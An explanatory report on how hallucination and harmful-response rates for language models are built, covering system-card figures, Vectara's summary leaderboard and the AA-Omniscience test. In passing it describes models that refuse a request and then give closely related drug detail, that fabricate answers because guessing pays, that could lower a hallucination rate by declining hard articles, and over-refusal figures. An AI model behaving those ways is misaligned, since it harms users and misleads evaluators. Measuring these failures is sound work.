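# What hallucination rates and harmful-response percentages show about the safety of language models

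## How the rates are made and what a safety claim needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, from patterns in its training data, which words are likely to come next. It can write true and false statements equally fluently, and it can help with harmful tasks, such as building a weapon. Developers and outside testers check for both problems by running a model on a set of prompts (the questions or instructions a user types) and usually publish the results as percentages. A hallucination rate is, roughly, the share of outputs that contain something false or unsupported. A harmful-response rate is the share that break a safety policy. The two rates come from separate tests. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a collection of safety results for two models, has one chapter on hallucinations and others on challenging prompts and on jailbreaks,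 which are attempts to get a model to break its rules.

Two figures from the autumn of 2026 are typical. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a 4.2% rate for a then-unreleased Google model on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. A system card is the document in which a developer reports safety tests of a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 99.53% of responses to harmful requests on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, were harmless, which leaves 0.47% harmful.

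A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records can't infer from Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience that about one summary in 24 will contain an error. In that test a model answers from memory, with no documents or web search, whereas a model that summarises a record is given the record. The hospital could fairly conclude that Gemini 4 Carbon seldom makes up an answer when it lacks a fact, which is useful, but it still wouldn't know how often a summary leaves out an allergy, or whether the doctor would notice.

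A regulator can learn a little more from Fable 5.1's score of 99.53% harmless responses. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and about one response in 213 helped with the harm. So the model, as set up on claude.ai, turns down nearly all the blunt requests in that collection. But the regulator can't work out how many people get dangerous help, because the percentage doesn't measure how many users ask for it. It also counts a tip on injecting drugs the same as a step towards a biological weapon. The score may understate the safety of the live product, since Anthropic ran the test without the extra monitoring it applies there.

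### Hallucination, refusal and harmful responses

A hallucination, in the broad sense, is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. The US standards agency NIST prefers the word confabulation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, divides hallucinations into failures of factuality, where the output disagrees with the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it disagrees with a text that the user supplied. If a user asks which US president removed General Douglas MacArthur from command in April 1951, naming anyone but Harry Truman is a failure of factuality. As an example of a faithfulness failure, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized reported that the regulator approved it in 2019.

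A summary can be faithful to its source without being true. If the article had misprinted the year as 2018, a summary that repeated 2018 would be faithful but false, and a test that checks summaries only against the source would pass it. The same test would fail a summary that silently corrected the year, because the correct year would not match the source.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use a narrower definition of "hallucination": output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the user's input. On their definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucinations without adding any knowledge, while giving it documents to consult improves factuality. This distinction matters to someone building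 a model, but it makes no difference to a nurse acting on a wrong dose, so the broad sense is better for judging safety.

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. It may decline because the request is dangerous or because it lacks the knowledge to answer, which researchers usually call abstention. A harmful response is one that a grader judges to break the safety policy. Anthropic counts a response as harmless if it did not facilitate the requested harm, so a model can pass without refusing by redirecting the user to something safer.

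A model that refused everything would score 100% harmless, so Anthropic also reports over-refusal, the share of benign prompts that the model declined. Fable 5.1 declined none of the benign prompts through the API, the interface other companies use to build on the model, and 0.34% of them on claude.ai.

### Four choices behind every rate

Evaluators must choose the prompts, the unit to count, the grader and the denominator before they can calculate a percentage. Each choice can change the result a lot, even when the model stays the same.

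The measured rate depends on the prompts used in the test. In Anthropic's child-safety tests through the API, 99.90% of Fable 5.1's responses to single harmful requests were harmless. Anthropic also had a simulated user work towards a harmful goal over a whole conversation, and scored each conversation instead of each response. The model behaved appropriately throughout in only 84% of these conversations, give or take 6 points. The rate also depends on the system prompt, which is text from the developer that precedes every conversation. On claude.ai, this prompt includes safety instructions. Across all 16 policy areas, the harmless rate on single requests was 99.53% with the system prompt and 94.67% without it, so harmful responses from the same model were about eleven times as common without it.

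The unit of a rate is whatever the tester counts, such as a claim, an answer, a summary or a conversation. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 generation of models, gives results in two units. For GPT-5-thinking, 4.5% of individual claims were incorrect, and 4.8% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the older o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. The rate therefore fell by 65% when measured by claims and by 78% when measured by responses. The unit can also change which of two models does worse. GPT-4o did very slightly worse than o3 by claims (12.9% against 12.7%), but o3 did worse by responses (22.0% against 20.6%).

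Those response figures count only responses with a major error. GPT-5-thinking made about seven and a half claims per response. If its errors fell at random, a 4.5% error rate per claim would put at least one wrong claim in roughly 29% of responses, six times the 4.8% on the chart. Either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a few responses, a difference that would matter to a user.

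A grader, either a person or a model, decides whether each output counts as an error or a violation, following rules that can be lenient or strict. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, instructs its human graders to mark a cautious answer as no hallucination. They give the same mark to an otherwise acceptable answer that contains some inaccurate information, though they must write out the inaccurate part. Anthropic grades its harmful-request test more strictly, in a way it describes as deliberately conservative. Many of the responses it flagged on illegal drugs actively discouraged use but failed because they included procedural detail.

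Answer keys contain mistakes too. Bang and colleagues had a language model write both the questions and the reference answers for one of their tests, then checked a subset and found 2.8% of the reference answers wrong. This many mistakes hardly matter when a model misses half the questions, but they could account for much of the measured error rate of a model whose true rate is 3% or 4%.

The denominator is the set of cases over which the tester computes the rate, and it is the easiest of the four to overlook. In the same test, Bang and colleagues asked 13 models 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Among them were two models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku, which declined most of the questions, and GPT-4o, which attempted nearly all of them. The first three rates below come from the published results, and the last two are calculated from them.

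| Share of questions | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, out of all questions | 63.6% | 4.1% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 17.7% | 52.6% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 51.3% | 45.2% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 18.7% | 43.3% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 22.7% | 91.3% |

Each of the last three rows could be called a "hallucination rate". GPT-4o looks slightly better in the first, more than twice as bad in the second, and four times as bad in the third. All three rates are valid, but they suit different uses. The rate over attempted questions suits a user who already has an answer and is deciding whether to trust it. The rate over all questions suits someone counting the wrong answers a service will give. The rate over questions not answered correctly measures how a model behaves when it lacks the answer. AA-Omniscience uses this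 last kind, as the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains.

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2% rate therefore corresponds to a smaller share of all the questions. According to Voss, the model belongs to a group that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The 4.2% applies only to the remaining questions, which are at most 55% of the total, so the model gave wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all the questions.

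### From error rates to expected harm

Reliability depends on how often a system makes errors, and safety depends on how often those errors lead to harm. A tool that often misspells street names is unreliable but fairly safe if a clerk corrects every address. A reliable tool can still be dangerous if its rare errors include tenfold overdoses that look like ordinary doses. A model can also do harm without making a factual mistake, for example by giving a poisoner accurate instructions.

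Getting from a rate to a safety claim takes some more quantities, and a simple formula shows which ones:

expected harm = number of uses × the sum, over all error types, of (frequency × share not detected × severity)

Frequency is how often an error of that type occurs per use. The share not detected is the fraction of those errors that no user or reviewer notices before acting. Severity is how much harm such an error does if someone acts on it, measured on one scale for all types. The sum can include harmful help as a separate error type, with a frequency equal to the harmful-response rate multiplied by the share of uses that involve a harmful request.

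Two hypothetical systems are each used 100,000 times. System A makes an error in 4% of uses, 2% of its errors are severe, and users catch 90% of the severe ones. System B makes an error in 1% of uses, but 20% of its errors are severe, and users catch 30% of the severe ones.

| Per 100,000 uses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe errors | 80 | 200 |
| Severe errors that users catch | 72 | 60 |
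| Severe errors that get through | 8 | 140 |

System B has an error rate of 1%, compared with 4% for the other system. But it lets through more than seventeen times as many severe errors, so a buyer who compared only the error rates would choose the wrong system.

System A is probably the worse choice, even though it makes fewer severe errors. Comparing only severe errors treats all the milder ones as harmless, and System A makes 3,920 of those against System B's 800. If nobody catches any of them and a mild error does one twentieth of the harm of a severe one, System A's errors do as much harm as 204 severe errors, and System B's as much as 180. System B is less harmful whenever a mild error does more than a little over 4% of the harm of a severe one. Anyone who uses the formula therefore has to defend the severity weights, and reasonable people will disagree about them.

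The factors can also depend on each other. Users who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so that as errors become less frequent, a larger share would go undetected, cancelling part of the gain. A headline hallucination rate gives only the frequency, usually for all error types combined, and the hospital would have to find the other factors itself.

### What single numbers do well

The percentages are still useful. Once the questions and grading rules exist, a tester can run every new version of a model through them with little effort, often using another model as the grader. A good test is also repeatable. Bang and colleagues generate fresh questions each time to keep the answers from leaking into training data, yet the standard deviation of a model's results across three runs averaged about one percentage point or less, and the models kept their relative ranking.

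These rates are most useful for catching a new version that has gotten worse. Anthropic's harmless-response rate through the API fell from 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, its previous release, to 94.67% for Fable 5.1, a drop larger than the margins of error on the two figures. The company then broke the result down by subject and found that most of the gap came from illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. The new model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but described how to inject more safely. People may disagree about how bad that answer is, but without the overall rate, nobody would have had much reason to look for it.

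These rates can be compared only when the test stays the same. Anthropic has updated its tests since the *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported a harmless-response rate of 98.76% for the older Claude Opus 4.1, and it warns that scores for earlier models differ from one system card to the next for that reason. The gap between 98.76% and 94.67% therefore doesn't show that Claude has been getting steadily worse. The drop from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 is meaningful because both figures come from the same table.

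## The Vectara leaderboard: errors in summaries of supplied documents

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from business documents, has tested how well language models summarise documents since November 2023. Unlike AA-Omniscience, the test gives the model a text to work from, which is the kind of test a hospital needs if it wants software to summarise patient records. The public leaderboard covers more than 100 models, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that contain something the source text does not support.

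### From article to percentage

Vectara sends the model an article and tells it to summarise the article in at most a fifth of the original length, using only what the article contains and without inferring anything. A program called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of such summaries.

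HHEM is a classifier that outputs a score and writes no text. Vectara trained it partly on summaries in which people had marked the unsupported passages. Many other tests use a large language model as the grader. Vectara objects in its blog post *HHEM 2.1* that such graders are slow and expensive, and that a model judging a similar model's work may share its blind spots.

The leaderboard also shows an answer rate, the share of articles that the model summarised. Vectara leaves declined articles out of the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its rate by declining hard articles, without writing better summaries. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 100 of them, a rate of 10%. If it had declined the 50 hardest articles, including 40 of the 100 in which it hallucinated, its rate would have been 60 out of 950, or 6.3%. Its answer rate would have been 95%, still high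 enough for the chart of leading models that Vectara published when it relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025.

### The change of test in 2025

The relaunch replaced the old test's 1,000 short documents, which were mostly news stories from CNN and the Daily Mail and had a median length of about 217 words. In the August 12, 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, 25 models had rates below 2%. Vectara was then comparing models on the 831 documents that all of them had summarised, so the best and worst of those 25 differed by only about eleven summaries with hallucinations. With so many rates close to zero, the test was not much use for choosing between models, and Vectara gave this clustering as a reason for replacing it.

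The new test has 7,731 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. The articles are up to 32,000 tokens long (the word fragments that models process), or about 24,000 words. Vectara classes about half as highly complex, such as a page from a technical manual on how a chip chooses its start-up mode. The larger collection cuts the chance error in each rate to about a third of its previous size.

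Vectara then ran many of the same models again. For several well-known ones it said only that the new rate was above 10%.

| Model | Old test, August 2025 | New test, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.4% at high reasoning effort, 4.9% at minimal | over 10% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 4.8% | over 10% |

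The clearest case is gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI released this model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, so Vectara could run the same model on both tests. Its hallucination rate still rose more than fourfold. The articles in the second test were longer and harder, and Vectara found higher rates on long, complex articles than on short, simple ones. Vectara had also rewritten the instructions to the model. The grader changed at some point as well. The August table came from HHEM-2.1, while DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's description of the project, lists HHEM-2.3 as the version in use by May 2026.

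The new test also changed the order of the models, so a buyer could not rely on the old ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had been behind 43 models in August, came first. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger reasoner that Google had just released, scored 13.6% and missed the top 25. Someone could correctly quote Vectara as reporting that GPT-5 hallucinates in 1.4% of summaries or in more than 10%, so the figure is of little use without the date and version of the test.

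### How often the classifier is wrong

Changing the grader can change a model's hallucination rate even when its summaries stay the same. In the first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, from November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a rate of 3.0% and Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, had 5.6%. By August 2025, GPT-4's rate had fallen by 40%, to 1.8%, and Llama 2 7B's had about doubled, to 11.3%. Their average summary lengths, 81.1 and 119.9 words, are identical in the two tables, so Vectara had evidently regraded the old summaries with a newer version of HHEM. Some of the shift could also come from the list of counted documents, which shrank whenever a newly added model refused to summarize one.

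Vectara's own researchers compared the public version of HHEM-2.1 with human judgements on four collections of summaries (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, EMNLP industry track). They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that HHEM flags and the share of sound summaries that it passes. Random guessing would score 50%. When HHEM judged whole summaries, it averaged 65.8% across the four collections, with scores ranging from 52.6% to 76.6%.

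HHEM's worst result came from a collection called FaithBench and is somewhat unfair, because the articles in FaithBench were chosen from those on which HHEM and other detectors disagreed. HHEM did well for its size, beating several larger programs. Large language models graded better, but even the best that Tamber and colleagues tried without worked examples averaged only 77.4%.

These error rates matter most when the reported hallucination rate is low. On the old test, HHEM flagged only 1.4% of GPT-5's summaries at high reasoning effort, so it can't have raised many false alarms. If its balanced accuracy there was 66%, it must have missed about two thirds of the hallucinated summaries, and GPT-5's true rate was a little over 4%. This is an illustration rather than a correction, because HHEM may well do better on short news stories than on the four collections. False alarms can also inflate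 the reported rate. If HHEM wrongly flagged 5% of sound summaries of long articles, a model that never hallucinated would have a rate of 5% on the new leaderboard.

Tamber and colleagues also built a more accurate grader, FaithJudge, which uses the human annotations in FaithBench. FaithBench has ten summaries of each of its 75 articles, written by ten different models, and annotators have marked the hallucinations in all of them. FaithJudge is a language model that reads nine of an article's summaries, along with the annotators' notes on which passages are unsupported, what the article says instead and how serious the problem is, and then grades the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, at its high reasoning setting, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries in which annotators had found an unwanted hallucination. It wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 that they considered consistent. Its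 balanced accuracy was 84%, while the same model without the notes reached at most 68.8%.

Those counts leave out 151 summaries on which the annotators' verdict was less clear-cut. In 84 of them the added material was benign, meaning that it was not in the article but general knowledge supported it. FaithJudge flagged 34 of these and passed 50. Human annotators often disagree about such cases too, and the right answer isn't obvious. A reader of a news summary may welcome a correct first name that the article left out, while a lawyer summarising a witness statement would want nothing added.

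The choice of grader also affects the ranking. Ten models make 45 pairs, and Vectara's existing leaderboard ordered 16 of them differently from the human annotators. FaithJudge reversed six, and a random order would reverse 22 or 23 on average. The comparison favours FaithJudge a little, because it graded the same 75 articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard used its whole collection. Even so, a buyer choosing between two models that are close together on an HHEM leaderboard should not rely much on which one is ahead.

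Tamber and colleagues tried three different judges and saw no clear sign of the bias Vectara worried about when models grade similar models. None of the judges ranked itself first. Both o3-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first, and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini first. FaithJudge's main drawback is that it needs human notes on other summaries of the same article, so a company can't simply use it to grade a summary of a new contract, which HHEM can do in moments.

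### Errors that a consistency check passes

A perfect grader would still miss some dangerous errors, because it would check only whether the article supports the summary. A summary that repeats a false statement from its source passes, as with the misprinted approval year in the earlier example. So does one that quotes an old price from a company's outdated price list. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* therefore overstates what the HHEM score measures when it describes the score as covering "unsupported or false statements".

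HHEM also does not check whether a summary leaves out something important. The instructions limit a summary to a fifth of the article's length, so every summary must omit most of the text. A summary of a patient's record that omits a penicillin allergy can get full marks if everything in it is correct. For a doctor about to prescribe an antibiotic, that omission could be worse than several invented details.

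The rate also gives every hallucinated summary the same weight. Suppose a medical record describes a patient's steady recovery on 5 mg of a drug. One summary describes the recovery as rapid, and another gives the dose as 50 mg. If HHEM detects both errors, each summary adds one to the count, and so would a single summary containing both. Some tests of clinical notes grade each error by severity, but Vectara's does not.

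A model can therefore score well by copying, since the article fully supports any sentence taken from it. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a system that simply reproduced some or all of the article would technically avoid hallucinations. Rewriting is riskier because a model that condenses three sentences into one may join two facts that the author kept apart. The newer length limit stops a model from returning the whole article, but it could still return the first fifth. That might be a decent summary of a news story, because reporters put the main facts at the top, but the first fifth of a contract may be mostly definitions and leave out how to end the agreement.

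A summary can mislead even when it copies its source word for word. A patient's record might state on page one that the patient takes 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, every day, and on page four that a doctor stopped the drug. A summary that copied only the first statement would mislead readers about the patient's treatment. A grader checking it against the record would find the exact statement there and quite possibly pass it.

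Summary length complicates comparisons in a similar way. In the August 2025 table, Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 107 words per summary and had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words and had a rate of 0.7%. Vectara counts summaries that contain errors, not individual false claims, which favors models that write short summaries because each one has fewer opportunities for error. Length can't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5 at high effort averaged 96 words and had a rate of 1.4%.

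### Why the test is narrow, and whom it helps

Vectara has good practical reasons for testing only summaries. A grader can check a summary against the supplied text. Arbitrary questions come with no such text, and outsiders don't know what data each model learned from. To judge any answer without a source, the grader itself would have to contain the relevant facts, and Vectara argues that it would presumably need to be at least as large as the models it was grading.

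The other reason is commercial relevance. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and a language model answers the user's question from the results. Vectara points out that the model is in effect summarising search results, so a test of summaries is a fair guide to how the model will behave.

Vectara's August 2025 table is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the rate is a good analogue for how truthful models are overall. Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model from Alibaba, had a rate of 3.7%, slightly better than the 4.2% of Claude Opus 4.1, which was then Anthropic's most capable model. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by then more than two years old, had a rate of 1.9%, while the far more capable o3 had 6.8%. These results are believable as measurements of how closely each model sticks to a short news story, but they would be a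 poor guide to which model to ask about history or medicine.

The rate is most informative for a company that wants a model to summarise its own reports, manuals or contracts, or to answer questions from them. Such a company mainly needs to know how often the model adds something the documents don't support, which Vectara tries to measure. But the test covers only part of the system. Vectara always gives the model the article to summarise, whereas a company's search software may retrieve the wrong contract, or last year's version of the right one.

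Such a company should start with the breakdowns rather than the overall rate. Vectara has published results by field, complexity and length for some models, and a law firm with 60-page agreements should care more about the results for long legal texts than those for sports reports. Nobody outside Vectara can check the grades on the new articles, because it keeps the articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them. Vectara also has a stake in the results, because it sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, came fifth in the August table.

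Buyers can avoid much of this problem by testing models on their own documents, which DEV.co recommends before any deployment. The free version of HHEM makes such a trial cheap, but people would still have to read a sample of the summaries it passed as well as those it flagged. The hospital could reasonably use the leaderboard to shortlist models, preferring one at 3.3% to one at 13.6%. It would then need clinicians to compare the summaries with real records, looking first for missing allergies and wrong doses.

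## The AA-Omniscience leaderboard: wrong answers and admitted ignorance

AA-Omniscience asks a model hard factual questions and, unlike Vectara's test, gives it nothing to read. The model must either answer from memory or say that it doesn't know.

The first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then revised or dropped ambiguous ones (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The researchers also tried the questions on models from several leading companies to make sure the final set was hard. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

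Memory matters even when a product can search the web, because a model needs some knowledge to search well. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to other software. A model that doesn't know the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 in October and said it had removed questions it had already published, as well as those that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also added new questions and revised faulty ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's description of its methods.

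### Four grades and three scores

In the prompt, the model is told to give only the answer, and that admitting it doesn't know is better than getting the answer wrong. In the first version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coal coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the response counts as not attempted.

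Some of the grading rules are debatable. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, although the grading instructions describe that answer as correct but incomplete. Another example in the instructions is an admission of not knowing who proposed a thought experiment, followed by the names of two people it could have been. The grader must mark this as not attempted, so a model can offer a wrong guess without penalty if it hedges first.

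Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from the grades:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The net score, which the company called the Omniscience Index in the first version, runs from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

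The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. As with Carbon's 4.2%, multiplying the rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions the model answered wrongly. A model with 65% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate failed to answer 35% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 48% of those, or about 17% of all questions. A model with 57% accuracy and an 86% rate gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions.

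With this denominator, a model's hallucination rate can rise even if it gives no more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If its developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. The new model is more useful to a user, but its rate has doubled to 10 out of 20, or 50%.

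A low rate also doesn't mean that a model's answers are trustworthy, as the comparison of Claude 3 Haiku with GPT-4o showed. In the first round of results, Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 81% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, against 39% for GPT-5, so Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%. Excluding partially correct answers, 58% of Haiku's answers and 56% of GPT-5's were wrong. Haiku's rate was lower because it gave far fewer answers, which is useful in a product that can search the web whenever the model doesn't know.

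### How a tiny model came first

In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the first version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next model's rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B has one billion parameters (the "1B" in its name), which are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest models have hundreds or thousands of times as many.

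By the formula, MiniCPM5-1B abstained or gave a partial answer on about 99% of the questions it didn't get right, so it was wrong on at most 1% of all questions, whatever its accuracy. For accuracy, the leaderboard's summary lists only the top three models, all from Anthropic and all at 65% or more. MiniCPM5-1B's accuracy was probably very low, because accuracy on this test rises with model size and the questions were hard even for the largest models. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have had a lower hallucination rate than MiniCPM5-1B, at 0%.

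The net score handles this case better, since a program that declined every question would get 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that in 2025 such a program would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested, because only three had scored above zero. The leading models have since improved so much that a score of 0 would no longer be near the top.

### The leaders in autumn 2026

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score as of November 1, 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate. The table combines these results with figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 28, 2026). The shares of wrong answers, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Fable 5.1 are calculated from the other figures.

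| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 4.6% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |

Argon and Fable 5.1 have the same net score, but out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got about 20 more right than Argon and about 20 more wrong. A researcher who looks up every answer anyway would do better with Fable 5.1, since a wrong suggestion wastes only a minute or two. Argon would be safer for someone who acts on the answer without checking.

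These positions may already be out of date. By November 18, three newer models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon) had passed Carbon on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests including this one (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

The change of questions also makes it hard to compare scores over time. On September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Gemini 4 Argon on the first version. Four weeks later, the model's rate on version 1.1 was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's only fell from 51% to 50%. One possible explanation is that Artificial Analysis had corrected faulty answer keys, which distort a low error rate far more than a high one. Artificial Analysis hasn't published a breakdown that would settle this. It does warn that most models have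 lower net scores on version 1.1 because the easy questions are gone, not because the models got worse.

There is little sign that developers trained their models on the published questions. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points.

### "4.2% of the time"

The 4.2% rate that Voss reported for Gemini 4 Carbon on November 13, 2026 doesn't match Artificial Analysis' figures, which are 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. Voss dates the 4.2% to an update on November 7, so a new run of the test could explain the difference. But Voss probably gave Carbon the figure for Argon, because the article calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, and a week earlier that description fitted Argon.

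The summary attached to the article also claims that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", which would misread the figure even if it named the right model. Argon's 4% means that it gave a wrong answer to about one in 25 of the questions it didn't get right, or about one in 50 of all the questions. Carbon was wrong on about 4.6% of all questions, so Voss's two mistakes nearly cancel out by coincidence. But 4.6% is still twice the maximum of 2.3% that follows from reading Voss's figure correctly.

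Misreading the rate this way usually makes a model look worse than it is. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The model was wrong on about 41% of the questions, which is a bad result but less than half the 88% that a reader could easily assume.

The share of all questions a model gets wrong also doesn't measure how often it will be wrong in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis picks questions that only an expert should be able to answer, and it doesn't let the models look anything up. Users would see far fewer errors when asking for simple facts such as the boiling point of water, though they might see more when asking about an obscure regional tax rule. Headlines can also misstate the ranking. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon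 the model "least likely to hallucinate" in a headline, when it was second to Argon.

### Why guessing pays, and what a penalty changes

Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, so Artificial Analysis subtracts a point for each one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that the lack of a penalty in most tests helps explain why models still make things up.

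On a typical test, a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score than abstaining if the model has any chance above zero of being right. A model with no information about someone's birthday can still name a date and have a 1 in 365 chance of a point. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

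Developers choose and tune models partly by their test scores, so over time this scoring favours models that guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at best. They conclude that adding a few specialised hallucination tests won't help much as long as the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

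Gemini 4 Argon shows how much the scoring can matter. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, its accuracy was 50%, five points below Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 below GPT-6 Astra. But when wrong answers counted against it, it scored 42, almost level with GPT-6 Astra's 43. Artificial Analysis also attributed part of the model's rise on the wider Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations. The scoring rewarded Google for making the model more cautious, though this doesn't prove that Google did so because of the scoring.

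Kalai and colleagues propose that testers pick a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects to earn

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should follow the instruction. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9 points, and a threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3. (The paper lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is a slip; a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of two thirds.)

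AA-Omniscience deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = 0.5. Its net score therefore rewards a model for answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. That threshold is reasonable for a pub quiz but much too low for a question about a drug dose. Jackson and colleagues have suggested cutting the penalty to half a point in a future version, so that a model that declined every question would rank lower. That would lower the threshold to one third and reward a model for answering even when it is probably wrong, as long as its chance of being right is above one third.

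The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. For example, two hypothetical models are each asked 100 questions. Model X gets 68 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 12, while Model Y gets 45 right and 3 wrong and abstains on 52.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −112 | 18 |
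| 0.95 | 19 | −312 | −12 |

X scores higher than Y at the penalty that AA-Omniscience uses. Y overtakes X once t passes 0.575, where a wrong answer loses about 1.35 points, so their order depends on the penalty even when penalties are fairly mild. At t = 0.95, Y is far ahead of X, but both scores are negative, so a program that declined every question would score higher than either.

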